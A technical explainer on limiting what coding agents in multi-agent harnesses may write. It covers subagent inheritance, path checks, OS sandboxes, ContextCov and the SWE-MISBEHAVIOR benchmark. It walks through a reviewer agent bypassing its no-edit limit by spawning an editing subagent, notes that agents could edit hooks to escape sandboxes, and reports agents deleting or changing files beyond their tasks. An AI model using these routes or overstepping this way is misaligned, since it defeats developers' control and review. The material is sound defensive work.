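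The experiment also doesn't measure how much a real limit on what an agent may change would hurt its performance. An agent with only `execute_code` can still write to any file its account can, and the researchers had switched off permission prompts and sandboxes in every run. The study does show that developers can remove many tools without lowering the pass rate, as long as the agent can still do the same things.

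### What a subagent inherits

A Claude Code subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation. It gets its own prompt, the project's CLAUDE.md files, a snapshot of the repository's status and a task message written by the agent that started it. If the developer tells the main session to leave the discount rules alone, the backend agent will know this only if the main session repeats it in the task message. The exception is a fork, a subagent that receives a copy of the whole conversation and exactly the same tools as its parent. Deny rules and hooks in the settings apply to every subagent automatically.

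A user's answer to a permission prompt can also extend permissions to other agents. When a background subagent needs permission for a tool call, Claude Code asks the user in the main session. If the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant covers everything in that session, including the main conversation. A developer who means to let only the test writer run a command may therefore let other agents with a shell run it too.

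When one agent starts another, the new agent's rights could come from its role or from its parent. Using only the role is risky, because the reviewer could then obtain the backend agent's rights by starting a backend agent. Using only the parent's rights would give a small documentation helper everything the main session can do. It is safer to give the child only what both its parent and its role allow:

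rights(child) = rights(parent) ∩ rights(role)

If the shop's reviewer starts a backend agent, the rule gives this result:

| | Reviewer | Backend role | Backend agent started by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May read | All four directories | `api/`, `tests/` | `api/`, `tests/` |
| May write | Nothing | `api/` | Nothing |
| May run | Nothing | The Python tests | Nothing |

The new agent can help the reviewer understand the server code but can't change it. If it starts another agent, that agent can't write either, and the same limit applies at every further layer.

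Neither harness fully follows this rule. In Claude Code, a subagent's tools depend on its own definition and on the main conversation's tools. Anthropic advises developers to withhold the `Agent` tool from a reviewer that should stay read-only, which would be unnecessary if the agents a reviewer started inherited its limits. In Codex, a child inherits its parent's sandbox policy by default. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, writes that the policy passes to every child, but according to OpenAI's documentation and Vaughan's own April post, a custom agent can override it. An override could presumably loosen the policy as well as tighten it.

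By default, Codex lets the main session start subagents but doesn't let those subagents start others. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation unless the developer changes the limit.

Under the intersection rule, an agent can't pass on a right it doesn't have, so an orchestrator that only plans the work could never start an agent able to edit `api/`. Madatha's unrestricted `orchestrator` tier avoids this, but it gives the most power to the agent that reads all the other agents' reports, any of which may repeat planted instructions. Another solution is to separate the right to assign work from the right to do it. A fixed list could let an orchestrator with no edit tool start the backend agent with that agent's usual rights, while preventing the reviewer from starting any agents.

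### The reviewer gets someone else to edit

Suppose a colleague wants the reviewer to have other agents check its findings, which is one of Anthropic's suggested uses for nested subagents. The colleague adds `Agent` to the reviewer's `tools` line and deletes it from `disallowedTools`. The reviewer still has no edit tool or shell. It then finds that `api/checkout.py` rounds the tax wrongly.

1. The reviewer calls the `Agent` tool and asks for the built-in general-purpose agent. Its task message reads, "Correct the rounding in `api/checkout.py`."
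2. Claude Code allows the call, because the reviewer now has that tool and is only one layer below the main conversation.
3. The new agent starts with every tool available to subagents, including `Edit`. It doesn't receive the reviewer's prompt, so it never sees the sentence "Do not edit files."
4. The new agent edits the file. If the main conversation asks before edits, the developer gets a request from a general-purpose agent to fix some rounding, and has little reason to refuse. In `acceptEdits` mode, the developer gets no request.
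5. The new agent reports back to the reviewer, which tells the main session that the rounding is correct.

Every agent used only the tools it had, and every check worked as intended, but the reviewer ordered a change and then approved it, so the change had no independent review. The intersection rule would have prevented this at the third step by starting the new agent without `Edit`. In Claude Code currently, the simplest fix is to remove `Agent` from the reviewer's tools again.

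The reviewer could also have messaged a backend agent that the orchestrator had started earlier. In Claude Code, an agent with the `SendMessage` tool can do this, and its message can even restart an agent that has finished. The intersection rule doesn't prevent this, because the backend agent is already allowed to edit `api/`. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Claude Code doesn't let a message approve a pending permission request or change another agent's permissions, but the backend agent doesn't need either to edit the file. The reviewer's definition therefore leaves out `SendMessage`.

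The shop wants the rounding fixed, so the reviewer needs a permitted way to ask for it. It can describe the fault in its final report, and the orchestrator can then assign the fix to the backend agent. Claude Code delivers the report under a header stating that instructions in the report carry no authority from the user. The resulting edit is the same as before, but the orchestrator now knows about it and can send it for a fresh review.

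### When delegated authority widens

In the example, a gap in the harness gave the new agent more rights than the reviewer had. Authority can also grow because agents describe tasks to each other in ordinary language. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority drift and gives the example of permission to inspect something turning into permission to edit the production configuration. In the shop, a developer might ask the orchestrator to find out why deployment is slow. The orchestrator asks a subagent to "sort out the slow deployment", and the subagent changes a file in `infra/`, although the developer asked only for an explanation and each message sounds reasonable.

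Li and colleagues use the term "constraint drift" for cases where a limit is present at the start of a job but stops governing what the agents do. Authority drift is one of the five kinds they describe, and another kind, memory drift, can easily lead to it. For example, a summary might reduce an instruction not to delete anything outside the `auth` directory to "clean up irrelevant files".

They propose keeping permissions in signed records outside the conversation. When one agent delegates work to another, the second receives a record, called a capability, that states its task, its scope, an expiry time and the authority it comes from. Before any critical action, a program works out what the action would change, then checks that the rules are up to date, the capability is still valid and the change is within its scope. If a check fails, the program blocks the action and records the reason.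 A vague task message can still mislead the deployment subagent about what to do, but a read-only capability wouldn't let it write in `infra/`.

This works only if every critical action goes through the checking program. The program also has to predict what each action will do, which is difficult for shell commands. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions can miss side effects and recommend containing or escalating an action when its effects are uncertain.

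The evidence for the approach is limited. The paper argues for a position and proposes a design, but it doesn't measure how often delegated authority widens or how often the proposed capabilities would prevent it. Its experiment covers leaks of private information instead. Li and colleagues applied filters to 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems from healthcare, finance, law and business. Sensitive information appeared in messages between agents or in their shared memory in 68.8% of the runs. Filtering only the final answers left that figure unchanged, but filtering messages and memory as well reduced it to 4.6%. That is a good reason to check what agents send each other, although recorded runs can't show how the agents would have adapted to the filters.

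## Restricting where an agent can write

The shop's backend agent needs an edit tool and a shell, so limiting its tools can't stop it from writing to `tests/`. Instead, code has to check where each write would go. The harness can check the path in a tool call, and the operating system can allow or block the write itself.

### Checking a path

Suppose the test writer, which may write only in `tests/`, asks to edit `tests/../api/checkout.py`. The path starts with `tests/`, but `..` means "go up one directory", so the file is really in `api/`. A sound check therefore finds the file's true location before comparing it with anything:

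1. Take the path from the tool call and make it absolute. If the repository is in `/shop`, the path becomes `/shop/tests/../api/checkout.py`.
2. Resolve it by following each `..` and each symbolic link, which is an entry in one directory that points to a file or directory elsewhere. This gives `/shop/api/checkout.py`.
3. Compare the result with the agent's permitted directories. The test writer has only `/shop/tests/`, so nothing matches.
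4. Refuse the edit unless there was a match. An error in an earlier step also leads to a refusal.

Symbolic links are easy to overlook when restricting writes by path. If `tests/fixtures` is a link to `infra/`, an edit to `tests/fixtures/deploy.yml` looks harmless but changes a deployment file. For this reason, *Tool configuration*, in the documentation for the multi-agent framework OpenMultiAgent, describes a check that resolves links before checking a path. A rule that permits every path beginning with `/shop/api` also permits `/shop/api-keys/`, because the prefix doesn't end with a slash.

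### Three requests to one routine

Rel(AI)Build has a path check called `validateWritePath`, which Madatha publishes as pseudocode. In plain words, it does this:

```
if the agent's tier is not "scribe": allow
shorten the path by removing "." and ".."
if any ".." is left over: refuse (TRAVERSAL)
if the path starts with none of the agent's directories: refuse (OUT_OF_SCOPE)
otherwise: allow
```

Three requests from the shop show how it works. Here the test writer is a `scribe` that can write only in `tests/`, and the backend agent is a `specialist`.

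| Agent | Requested path | What the routine does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test writer | `tests/test_checkout.py` | Finds that the path starts with `tests/` | Allowed |
| Test writer | `tests/../api/checkout.py` | Shortens the path to `api/checkout.py`, which doesn't start with `tests/` | Refused as out of scope |
| Backend agent | `tests/test_checkout.py` | Stops at its first line, because the agent isn't a scribe | Allowed |

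The traversal error catches paths that lead outside the repository. For example, `tests/../../notes.txt` shortens to `../notes.txt`, which still contains `..`.

The last request in the table is the edit from the tax example, in which the backend agent changes a test to match its own code. The routine doesn't check the path. It treats the `operations`, `specialist` and `orchestrator` tiers alike, and these are the three tiers with a shell. An agent with a shell could bypass a check on its edit tool, but the check would still be worth having because an agent that alters a test by accident would probably try the edit tool first, and a refusal might stop it.

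Rel(AI)Build has a separate blocklist that does apply to every tier. It covers commands and paths known from past attacks on software suppliers, such as the locations used to make programs start automatically. It probably doesn't include `tests/`.

It is also unclear when the routine runs. Madatha writes that the traversal defence runs before Rel(AI)Build converts a definition into a harness's format, which is long before any agent writes a file. The hooks that Rel(AI)Build installs in Claude Code run before each write, but Madatha describes them as screening the file's content. Unless something calls `validateWritePath` before each write, the routine can check only the directories that a definition declares. It rejected disguised paths in conformance tests, but Madatha stresses that these tests used inputs made to be caught.

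A team that copies the routine should change two more things. The pseudocode has no step for symbolic links, and its first line would let an agent with a misspelled tier write anywhere. (In Rel(AI)Build itself, a validator that checks tier names should catch the misspelling earlier.)

### Why the check doesn't bind the shell

OpenMultiAgent applies its path check to five built-in tools, for reading, writing, editing and two kinds of search. The documentation warns that the shell isn't covered, since a command can name a file outside the directory. It advises developers who need real containment to withhold the shell or isolate the whole process.

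A harness could try to find the paths in each command. That works for `rm tests/test_checkout.py`, where the path is visible, but not for the short Python script in the tax example. Even if the harness read the script first, it could miss a path that the script builds while running.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a tool call before it starts, but loses control once the call has launched another program. Attackers often exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a forbidden one. The guidance comes from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses.

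The operating system can restrict where an agent writes, however the agent phrases its commands. A Python script, a compiler and a text editor all have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file for writing. The kernel can therefore block writes to `tests/` by every program the backend agent starts.

Some harnesses edit files themselves, without starting another program, and a sandbox that wraps only the commands won't cover those edits. A developer then needs the path check as well, or has to put the entire harness in the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development environment, including hooks and the scripts that start MCP servers.

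### Landlock, bubblewrap and Seatbelt

Linux and macOS already have mechanisms for limiting what a process can write. They differ mainly in how a program sets the limits.

| Mechanism | System | Who sets the limits | How it restricts writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Linux | The process itself, usually just before it turns into the command | The kernel holds a list of directories and permitted operations, and refuses the rest |
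| bubblewrap | Linux | The program that launches the command | The command gets its own view of the disk, in which each directory is writable, read-only or missing |
| Seatbelt | macOS | The program that launches the command | The kernel applies a written policy of `allow` and `deny` rules |

All of these mechanisms apply their limits before the agent's command starts. Child processes inherit the limits, so a script can't escape them by starting another script. The limits also last as long as the process does. Help Net Security's article *Nono* makes this point about Landlock and Seatbelt, which the open-source tool Nono uses to confine agents. When the kernel refuses a write, the script gets an ordinary "permission denied" error, which the harness returns to the model as the command's output.

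On a Mac, Codex writes a Seatbelt policy each time it runs a command, according to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026). A simplified version of the policy first denies everything, then allows reading anywhere and writing in the project. It then denies writes to the project's `.git` and `.codex` directories, and finally denies all network access.

On Linux, the bubblewrap command that Vaughan describes first makes the whole disk read-only with `--ro-bind / /`, then makes the current directory writable again with `--bind $CWD $CWD`. Six months earlier, Willison (2025) had found that Codex used Landlock to restrict file access on Linux (*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). Landlock imposed much the same limits, so the mechanism can apparently change without users noticing.

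Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows has no ready-made sandbox that suits a coding agent. AppContainer, Windows' built-in sandbox for apps, is designed for programs whose needs are known in advance, but an agent may run any compiler or script. Wiesen's team at OpenAI built its own sandbox using security identifiers (SIDs), the identities to which Windows attaches permissions.

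The setup program creates a SID called `sandbox-write` that belongs to no real user. It gives this SID write access to the workspace but explicitly denies it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. Codex then launches each command so that a write succeeds only if both the account running the command and at least one SID on a short list have permission. The list includes `sandbox-write` and the SID for "Everyone", so a folder that Windows lets everyone write to presumably stays writable.

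### What Codex allows by default

OpenAI explained its choices in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. These are the defaults when the workspace is a Git repository:

| Default | OpenAI's reason | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Commands can write in the workspace | Codex can edit code without asking about every change | Any file there can change |
| `.git` and `.codex` are read-only | Commands can't directly change Git's hooks or Codex's own configuration | `git commit` writes in `.git`, so it needs extra permission |
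| Commands can read nearly everything the user can | Compilers and build tools need files from outside the repository | Files that contain API keys may be readable |
| Commands have no network access | They can't upload what they read | They can't download dependencies either |

The drawback of the read-only `.git` directory follows from how Git works. OpenAI names some of the other drawbacks in the table, and the rest follow directly from the permissions.

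OpenAI concedes that a harmful action can stay within all of these limits. An agent may write to a workspace file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, such as an installed package that the developer's editor uses. Git often ignores installed packages, so the change might not appear among the modified files. OpenAI relies on the model's training to reduce this risk because the sandbox can't distinguish harmful edits from useful ones.

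The larger problem for the shop is that the default workspace is the whole repository, so the backend agent could edit `tests/`, `web/` and even `infra/` without leaving the sandbox. The defaults protect the developer's computer from the agents, but not one agent's directory from another agent. The configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* allows even wider access. It makes the entire `~/development` folder writable, so an agent working on one project there could change the others. A separate file restricts users to the read-only and workspace-write modes, so nobody can switch the sandbox off.

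### How the defaults compare with NVIDIA's list

NVIDIA lists three controls as mandatory: restricting network access, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. Codex applies the first two by default but only part of the third. NVIDIA intends the third to protect instruction files such as CLAUDE.md as well as settings. Codex's equivalent, AGENTS.md, is usually at the top of the repository and isn't among the protected paths that OpenAI and Wiesen name.

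NVIDIA and OpenAI disagree about whether to block agents from reading files outside the workspace. NVIDIA recommends the block but doesn't make it mandatory. OpenAI thinks it would break too many ordinary builds. The right choice probably depends on what else is on the machine. A developer's laptop often holds passwords and private keys, while a server set up just for agents may hold none.

NVIDIA also recommends running the sandbox on a separate kernel, in a virtual machine, in case someone finds a flaw in the computer's main one. Codex instead restricts commands in the environment that the developer already has, because OpenAI found that copying that environment into a container can take a lot of work. (The cloud version of Codex is different, and runs in containers that OpenAI manages, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.)

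Willison (2026) describes three prototypes that take the other approach in *External sandboxes for coding agents*. Claude Code, Codex or a third harness called Pi sends its commands to a separate Linux system that contains only the folders the developer has allowed. The agent therefore can't read or change a forgotten password file in another folder. But the developer has to install the project's compilers and libraries in the new system.

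### Keeping permission files out of every agent's reach

If the shop's backend agent could write anywhere in the repository, it could add the `Edit` tool to the reviewer's definition, delete a deny rule from `.claude/settings.json`, or change a hook script to approve everything. The checks would still run, but they would apply rules an agent had written. No agent should therefore be able to write to role definitions, harness settings, hook scripts, Git's configuration, or the sandbox's settings.

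An agent that can write these files may also be able to leave the sandbox. According to NVIDIA, hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside it, so an agent could put a command in a hook and wait for the harness to run it. If the changed hook gets into the repository, it can affect everyone who clones it. NVIDIA wants people to edit these files by hand, with no option in the harness to approve an agent's change. This is strict, but NVIDIA warns that developers who see many approval requests start to accept them without reading.

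The shop's permissions table needs no special rule for this, because it lists the directories where each agent may write and `.claude/` isn't one of them. A sandbox that starts with a writable workspace needs an exception for every sensitive file, and someone has to keep that list complete. If the shop uses both Claude Code and Codex, an agent running in Codex might be able to change the roles of the Claude Code agents. Codex protects `.codex`, but OpenAI and Wiesen don't mention `.claude/`. A developer who uses two harnesses should test whether agents in one can change the roles defined in the other.

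Directory rules leave a gap if the harness loads instruction files from subdirectories. The backend agent could create `api/CLAUDE.md`, which is within its scope, and other agents might follow it. Blocking agents from writing files with that name in any directory would close the gap.

Another safeguard is to ignore a changed permission file until someone has approved it. GitLab reads the configuration for its agents only from the repository's default branch. An agent can edit the file on its own branch, but the edit has no effect until it is merged.

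A limit can also disappear without anyone changing a permission file. If GitLab's sandbox can't start, for example because the job lacks the necessary privileges, the agent runs without it and the log shows a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. GitLab says this isn't a complete guarantee, because a project with its own container image also supplies its own copy of the sandbox program. The file that specifies the image therefore belongs on the list of protected files too.

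### Giving four agents four write scopes

A per-session sandbox applies the same limits to everything that runs in the session, which is how OpenAI describes permission profiles. A custom agent in Codex can have its own `sandbox_mode`, but choosing between read-only and workspace-write only separates the reviewer from the other three agents, without limiting any of them to `api/` or `web/`.

One solution is to run each agent in its own session. Wiesen describes the workspace as the directory in which Codex is running, so a developer could start the backend agent in `api/`, the frontend agent in `web/` and the test writer in `tests/`. OpenAI's documented `writable_roots` setting could add a directory for an agent that needs more than one. Because read access extends beyond the workspace, each agent could still read the others' code, but it could also read `infra/`, which the shop's table forbids.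 Separate worktrees wouldn't be enough on their own, because each worktree contains all four directories.

The other solution is to keep one session and have the harness launch each command in the sandbox of the agent that asked for it. For the backend agent on Linux, the harness could run the Python tests like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
      --bind /shop/api /shop/api \
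      --tmpfs /shop/web --tmpfs /shop/infra \
      python -m pytest /shop/tests
```

The command makes the disk read-only and then makes `api/` writable. Each `--tmpfs` puts an empty temporary directory in place of the real one, which gives the tests somewhere to store scratch files and hides `web/` and `infra/`. The command for the frontend agent would make `web/` writable and hide only `infra/`. (This is a sketch that covers files only. A real version would also hide the developer's private keys and restrict the network.)

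The harness has to choose the right command for each agent. It must take the agent's identity from its own records, because a model could write any name in a tool call. The edit tool also needs a path check with the same four scopes, because the sandbox doesn't restrict writes made through that tool.

Several products offer parts of this. In April, Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reported that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents can use several sandboxes in one run and send subagents to separate ones. OpenMultiAgent lets a developer set a different directory for each agent, but that directory limits both reading and writing, so the test writer can't be allowed to read `api/` while writing only in `tests/`. On Windows, a separate SID for each agent would be a natural extension of Codex's design, although Wiesen warns that changing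 the permissions on a large workspace can be slow.

Even when all four sandboxes are set up correctly, one agent's code can change files that the agent has no access to, because the limits depend on which agent runs the code rather than which agent wrote it. When the test writer runs the tests, the tests execute the backend agent's code from `api/` in the test writer's sandbox, where `tests/` is writable. A faulty cleanup function in `api/` could then delete test files, even though the backend agent has no access to them.

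The shop can prevent this by running tests with the whole repository read-only, whichever agent requests them. The sandbox's permissions would then have to change from one tool call to the next. According to Help Net Security, Nono gives each tool call access only to the files it needs and removes that access when the call ends.

### A benchmark with one shared editor

A simpler arrangement lets agents request changes without giving them any way to write. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses something close to this to compare six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each task comes with existing code, a goal such as higher accuracy, and a fixed list of files the agent may edit.

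An agent proposes an idea and writes it as an editing instruction. The benchmark's own code editor turns the instruction into a change with a single call to a language model, and logs the full prompt and the resulting patch. The benchmark then runs the modified code and returns the results, which the agent uses to choose its next idea. After 100 runs, the benchmark tests the best version on data that the agent has never seen.

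The description of this process doesn't specify how the editor handles a request to change an unlisted file. But a refusal would be easy to add, because every edit passes through one program, which can check each patch against the list before applying it. There is no separate shell tool to restrict, and the log records each agent's requests as well as the resulting changes.

Zou and colleagues wanted a fair comparison rather than security. Agents usually come with their own editors, so a better score could be due to a better editor. They report no attempts to edit other files, and each agent worked alone, but their results show that quite different agents can work through a shared editor. All six agents completed the benchmark with the same model, GPT-5.4, in 324 runs. The simplest, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, did almost as well as the most complex (an average normalized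 improvement of 0.192 against 0.193).

The shop could use one editor with a separate list of editable files for each agent. This would also settle which of Rel(AI)Build's tiers suits the test writer. The harness could run the tests and return the results, as the benchmark does, so the test writer could be an ordinary `scribe` with no shell. This setup would require an extra model call for every edit and give agents less freedom to try out commands while looking for a fault. The tests would still need a sandbox, because the list limits which files the editor can change but not what the edited code does when it runs.

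## Restricting programming languages and kinds of change

The shop's directories separate its languages, with Python in `api/` and TypeScript in `web/`. In repositories that mix languages within a directory, a path check can't keep a Python agent out of the TypeScript. Some harnesses let a developer limit an agent by file type instead. Other tools parse the code, so they can restrict the kind of change, for example by letting an agent rewrite a function but not alter its parameters.

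### Patterns on file names

In IBM's coding agent, Bob, a role is called a mode. One example in IBM's *custom modes* is an expert in shell scripts with these permissions:

```
groups:
  - read
  - - edit
    - fileRegex: \.(sh|bash|zsh)$
      description: Shell script files only
  - execute
```

`fileRegex` holds a regular expression, a pattern that the harness compares with the file's path. This one matches paths that end in `.sh`, `.bash` or `.zsh`, so the mode can't use the edit tool on a Python file. A pattern can also include a directory. The shop could give its backend agent `^api/.*\.py$`, which matches Python files in `api/`. It also matches `api/../tests/test_checkout.py`, which leads to a file in `tests/`, so the harness has to resolve the path before comparing it.

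Two other harnesses offered the same kind of limit in 2025, according to Roo Code's *custom modes* and Kilo Code's *custom modes*.

The last line of IBM's example, `execute`, lets the mode run commands, which the pattern doesn't restrict. A developer can withhold commands by leaving that line out. According to *Custom modes*, another page of IBM's documentation, a misspelled group name grants the mode no access.

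Patterns are easy to get slightly wrong. IBM lists one that accepts JavaScript and TypeScript files unless the path contains `test` or `spec`, so it would also reject `latest-orders.ts` and `inspector.ts`. Somebody would soon notice that mistake because it blocks legitimate work.

An overly wide pattern is harder to spot. The documentation writer role in Kilo Code's example can edit any file ending in `.md`, including CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and Claude Code's role definitions. These files need a separate rule to protect them.

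### Where the file type misleads

One file can contain several languages, and an ordinary extension can hide an unusual purpose. The shop might have files like these:

| File | Apparent type | What an agent could change in it |
|---|---|---|
| `api/orders.py` | Python | An SQL query that deletes old orders, written as a string |
| `web/index.html` | HTML | JavaScript in a script element |
| `web/client.ts` | TypeScript | Code that a program generates from the server's list of requests |
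| `web/package.json` | Data | Commands that run when someone installs or builds the project |
| `api/Dockerfile` | No extension | The system on which the server runs |

An agent limited to Python can still damage the database, and an agent that may edit only HTML can still add a script to a page. The shop could make the patterns more accurate by moving its SQL into `.sql` files and its scripts into `.ts` files.

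The frontend agent can edit the generated file, but the next build will overwrite the edit, so it is better to exclude the file by name and have the agent request a change to the source it is generated from. Build configuration also needs to be excluded by name, because its extension is a poor guide to what it can do.

### Checking the structure of the code

A parser turns source text into a syntax tree, whose parts are functions, parameters, imports, strings and so on. A check can use these parts to restrict what an agent changes within a file. Suppose the backend agent should correct the function `add_tax(price, rate)` without affecting anything else in `api/checkout.py`:

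1. Parse the file as it was before the edit and as it would be afterwards.
2. Find `add_tax` in both trees.
3. Compare its name and parameters, and all the code outside it.
4. Refuse the edit if any of these differ, or if either version doesn't parse.

An agent that may edit only the body of one function can fix the rounding inside it. It can't add a `currency` parameter, which might break the code that calls the function. It also can't rewrite the discount rules elsewhere in the same file, an unrequested change that a path check would allow. The drawback is that someone has to name the permitted function for each task.

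Parsing a file doesn't automatically identify other languages embedded in it. A Python parser treats an SQL query as a string. A second parser could read that string, but not if the program assembles the query from pieces while it runs.

### ContextCov: checks generated from an instruction file

Writing a check for every rule takes work. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a system that generates the checks from files such as AGENTS.md.

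ContextCov first splits the instruction file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and "Testing", a language model rewrites it as a rule about backend tests. The model then sorts each rule into one of four kinds, and Claude Code writes the check. Sharma illustrates them with the instructions for Microsoft's editor VS Code:

| Kind of rule | Example | How ContextCov checks it |
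|---|---|---|
| Process | Never run `npm run compile` | A wrapper script inspects the command before it runs |
| Source | Don't put parentheses around a single arrow-function parameter | A query searches the syntax tree |
| Architecture, by structure | Files in `workbench/` belong in one of four subdirectories | A program examines the file locations and imports |
| Architecture, by meaning | A component must not use another component's storage keys | A language model judges the code |

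To enforce process rules, ContextCov creates a small script with the same name as the real program, such as `npm`, and puts it where the shell looks first. The script runs the relevant checks and either starts the real `npm` or exits with an error. An agent that calls `npm` by its full path would bypass the script. Sharma presents ContextCov as protection against a well-meaning agent's mistakes, not as a security sandbox.

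ContextCov checks source code with Tree-sitter, a parsing library that handles many languages. It includes Tree-sitter grammars for Python, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go and Rust, and picks one by file extension, so these checks would presumably miss a script inside an HTML page.

To check architectural rules, ContextCov builds a dependency graph that records which modules import which others. In the shop, a rule that `api/` must not depend on `tests/` would forbid any module in `api/` from importing one in `tests/`. The graph can also reveal cycles, such as two modules that import each other.

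The checks also have different consequences. A process check blocks the command, while source and architecture checks report problems in code the agent has already written so that it can correct them. When a check relies on a language model's judgment, ContextCov only warns, because the model may be wrong.

ContextCov interprets vague rules strictly. For example, it enforces "Use pnpm" by blocking three competing package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for only one directory. Sharma argues that a developer can clarify a rule that proves too strict, whereas a lenient reading might let violations accumulate unnoticed. Developers can read and edit the generated checks before using them.

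### How accurate the checks were

Sharma tested ContextCov on 12 Python repositories. The repositories had no suitable instruction files, so a language model wrote some from the projects' documentation and settings. ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks, which found 5,435 apparent violations in the existing code. Human annotators examined 384 of these and judged 82.8% to be real. The test doesn't show how many violations the checks missed.

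Agents using GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 real software issues. Every agent had the instruction file in its input. Some also got up to five rounds of feedback from either ContextCov or a second language model that reviewed their work.

| Feedback | Patches without violations | Violations per patch | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 0.62 | 53.0% |
| Language model | 50.3% | 1.01 | 52.3% |
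| ContextCov | 88.3% | 0.14 | 57.3% |

The improvement from 67.0% to 88.3% is large, but ContextCov used the same checks to give the agent feedback and to compute the final score. The result shows that an agent can usually satisfy a check when it receives an exact error message. It is weaker evidence that the agent did what the developers wanted, since some of the checks were wrong.

The result for language model feedback is harder to trust. The preprint reports the same figures, 151 clean patches and 1.01 complaints per patch, for a separate test in which the reviewing model scored those patches itself. This may be a copying error, so it is unclear whether model feedback made compliance worse.

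The extra issues solved are encouraging but may be due to chance. The difference between ContextCov and no feedback has a *p*-value of 0.031, which would not remain significant after a standard correction for the study's three comparisons. There is no sign that the checks stopped agents from solving issues, but they raised the mean time per task from 328 seconds without feedback to 422 seconds.

ContextCov also applies the same rules to every agent in a repository. To enforce the shop's four roles, it would need a separate set of checks for each.

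### What agents change when nobody asks

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go beyond small, precise tasks. Its benchmark has 7,427 samples from 115 Python repositories, and each agent attempted 1,000 of them.

| Category | Task | Samples | Attempted per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Complete a function and return only that function | 1,253 | 200 |
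| Code generation | Complete a function in its file | 1,253 | 200 |
| Code generation | Complete a function using code from other files | 570 | 200 |
| File management | Delete a named file | 1,000 | 50 |
| File management | Find and delete a file that doesn't belong | 1,050 | 50 |
| File management | Move a function to a new file | 904 | 50 |
| File management | Move a function to an existing file | 257 | 50 |
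| System interaction | Run a function | 570 | 100 |
| System interaction | Test a function | 570 | 100 |

Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the repository. A program then compares the files with the originals and looks for any that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked. It ignores caches and temporary files that the agent removed. A parser also compares the target file with a reference version to find broken syntax and unwanted changes to imports, parameters or existing text.

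Seven of the 11 measures work this way. For the other four, Gemini 3 Flash reads the agent's log and judges whether the agent read the right files, changed its environment unnecessarily, wasted resources or failed the task. Its judgments about the environment and resources matched human labels more than 92% of the time. But because violations were rare, this agreement was no better than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa was about zero), so those two measures are weak.

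The table shows the average rate across all 11 measures:

| Agent | Model | Code generation | File management | System interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | GPT-5 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| smolagents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.9% | 16.9% | 14.5% |
| smolagents | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 10.7% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 10.0% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.1% | 16.4% | 25.1% |
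| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 8.7% | 15.1% | 17.1% |
| Agno | GPT-5 | 19.4% | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Agno | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.3% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| Agno | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 13.5% | 17.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 8.5% | 19.0% |

These averages mix serious and trivial faults. The highest rate for a single measure, 98.5%, is for agents that missed a relevant file or read an irrelevant one, which often doesn't involve exceeding a permission. Agents made unwanted changes to a function's existing content in up to 59.3% of code-generation tasks, but this figure counts only changes to docstrings, the descriptions at the top of functions.

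The file comparisons are more relevant to permissions. In 92% of attempts to find and delete one misplaced file, smolagents with GPT-5 deleted something it should have kept. In the tasks that involved only running or testing a function, OpenHands with Gemini changed existing files in 30% of attempts, and Claude Code did so in 8.5%. Claude Code also left new files behind in 79% of attempts. Many of those were probably test scripts, and leaving them behind is much less harmful than deleting source code.

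The harness seems to matter as well as the model. With the same Gemini model and tasks, smolagents changed existing files in 11% of attempts, and OpenHands did so in 30%. Do and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands' file tool, which combines reading and writing, so the agent can write even when its task only requires reading. Agno's rate was 2%, but it failed 97.5% of these tasks and may have done too little to cause damage.

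### Five narrow tools and a selector

Do and colleagues then tried to reduce these faults with Gemini 2.5 Flash in smolagents and OpenHands. They wrote 12 guidelines, such as to limit changes to what the task requires, and five tools for Python code:

- `find_reference_files` lists the files that refer to a function.
- `find_local_import_dependencies` lists the project's own modules that a file imports.
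- `extract_function_definition` returns a function with notes on the code it needs from the same file.
- `write_function_implementation` replaces the body of one function and keeps its docstring.
- `remove_function_definition` deletes one function from a file.

The full system, CODE-KIT, adds a selector, Gemini 3 Flash, which reads the task and picks the smallest set of guidelines and tools that should be enough.

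| Setup | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| All guidelines | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| All five tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.1% | 12.3% |

On average across the 11 measures, CODE-KIT cut the rate by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. With the Qwen model, the average reductions were 12% and 32%, respectively.

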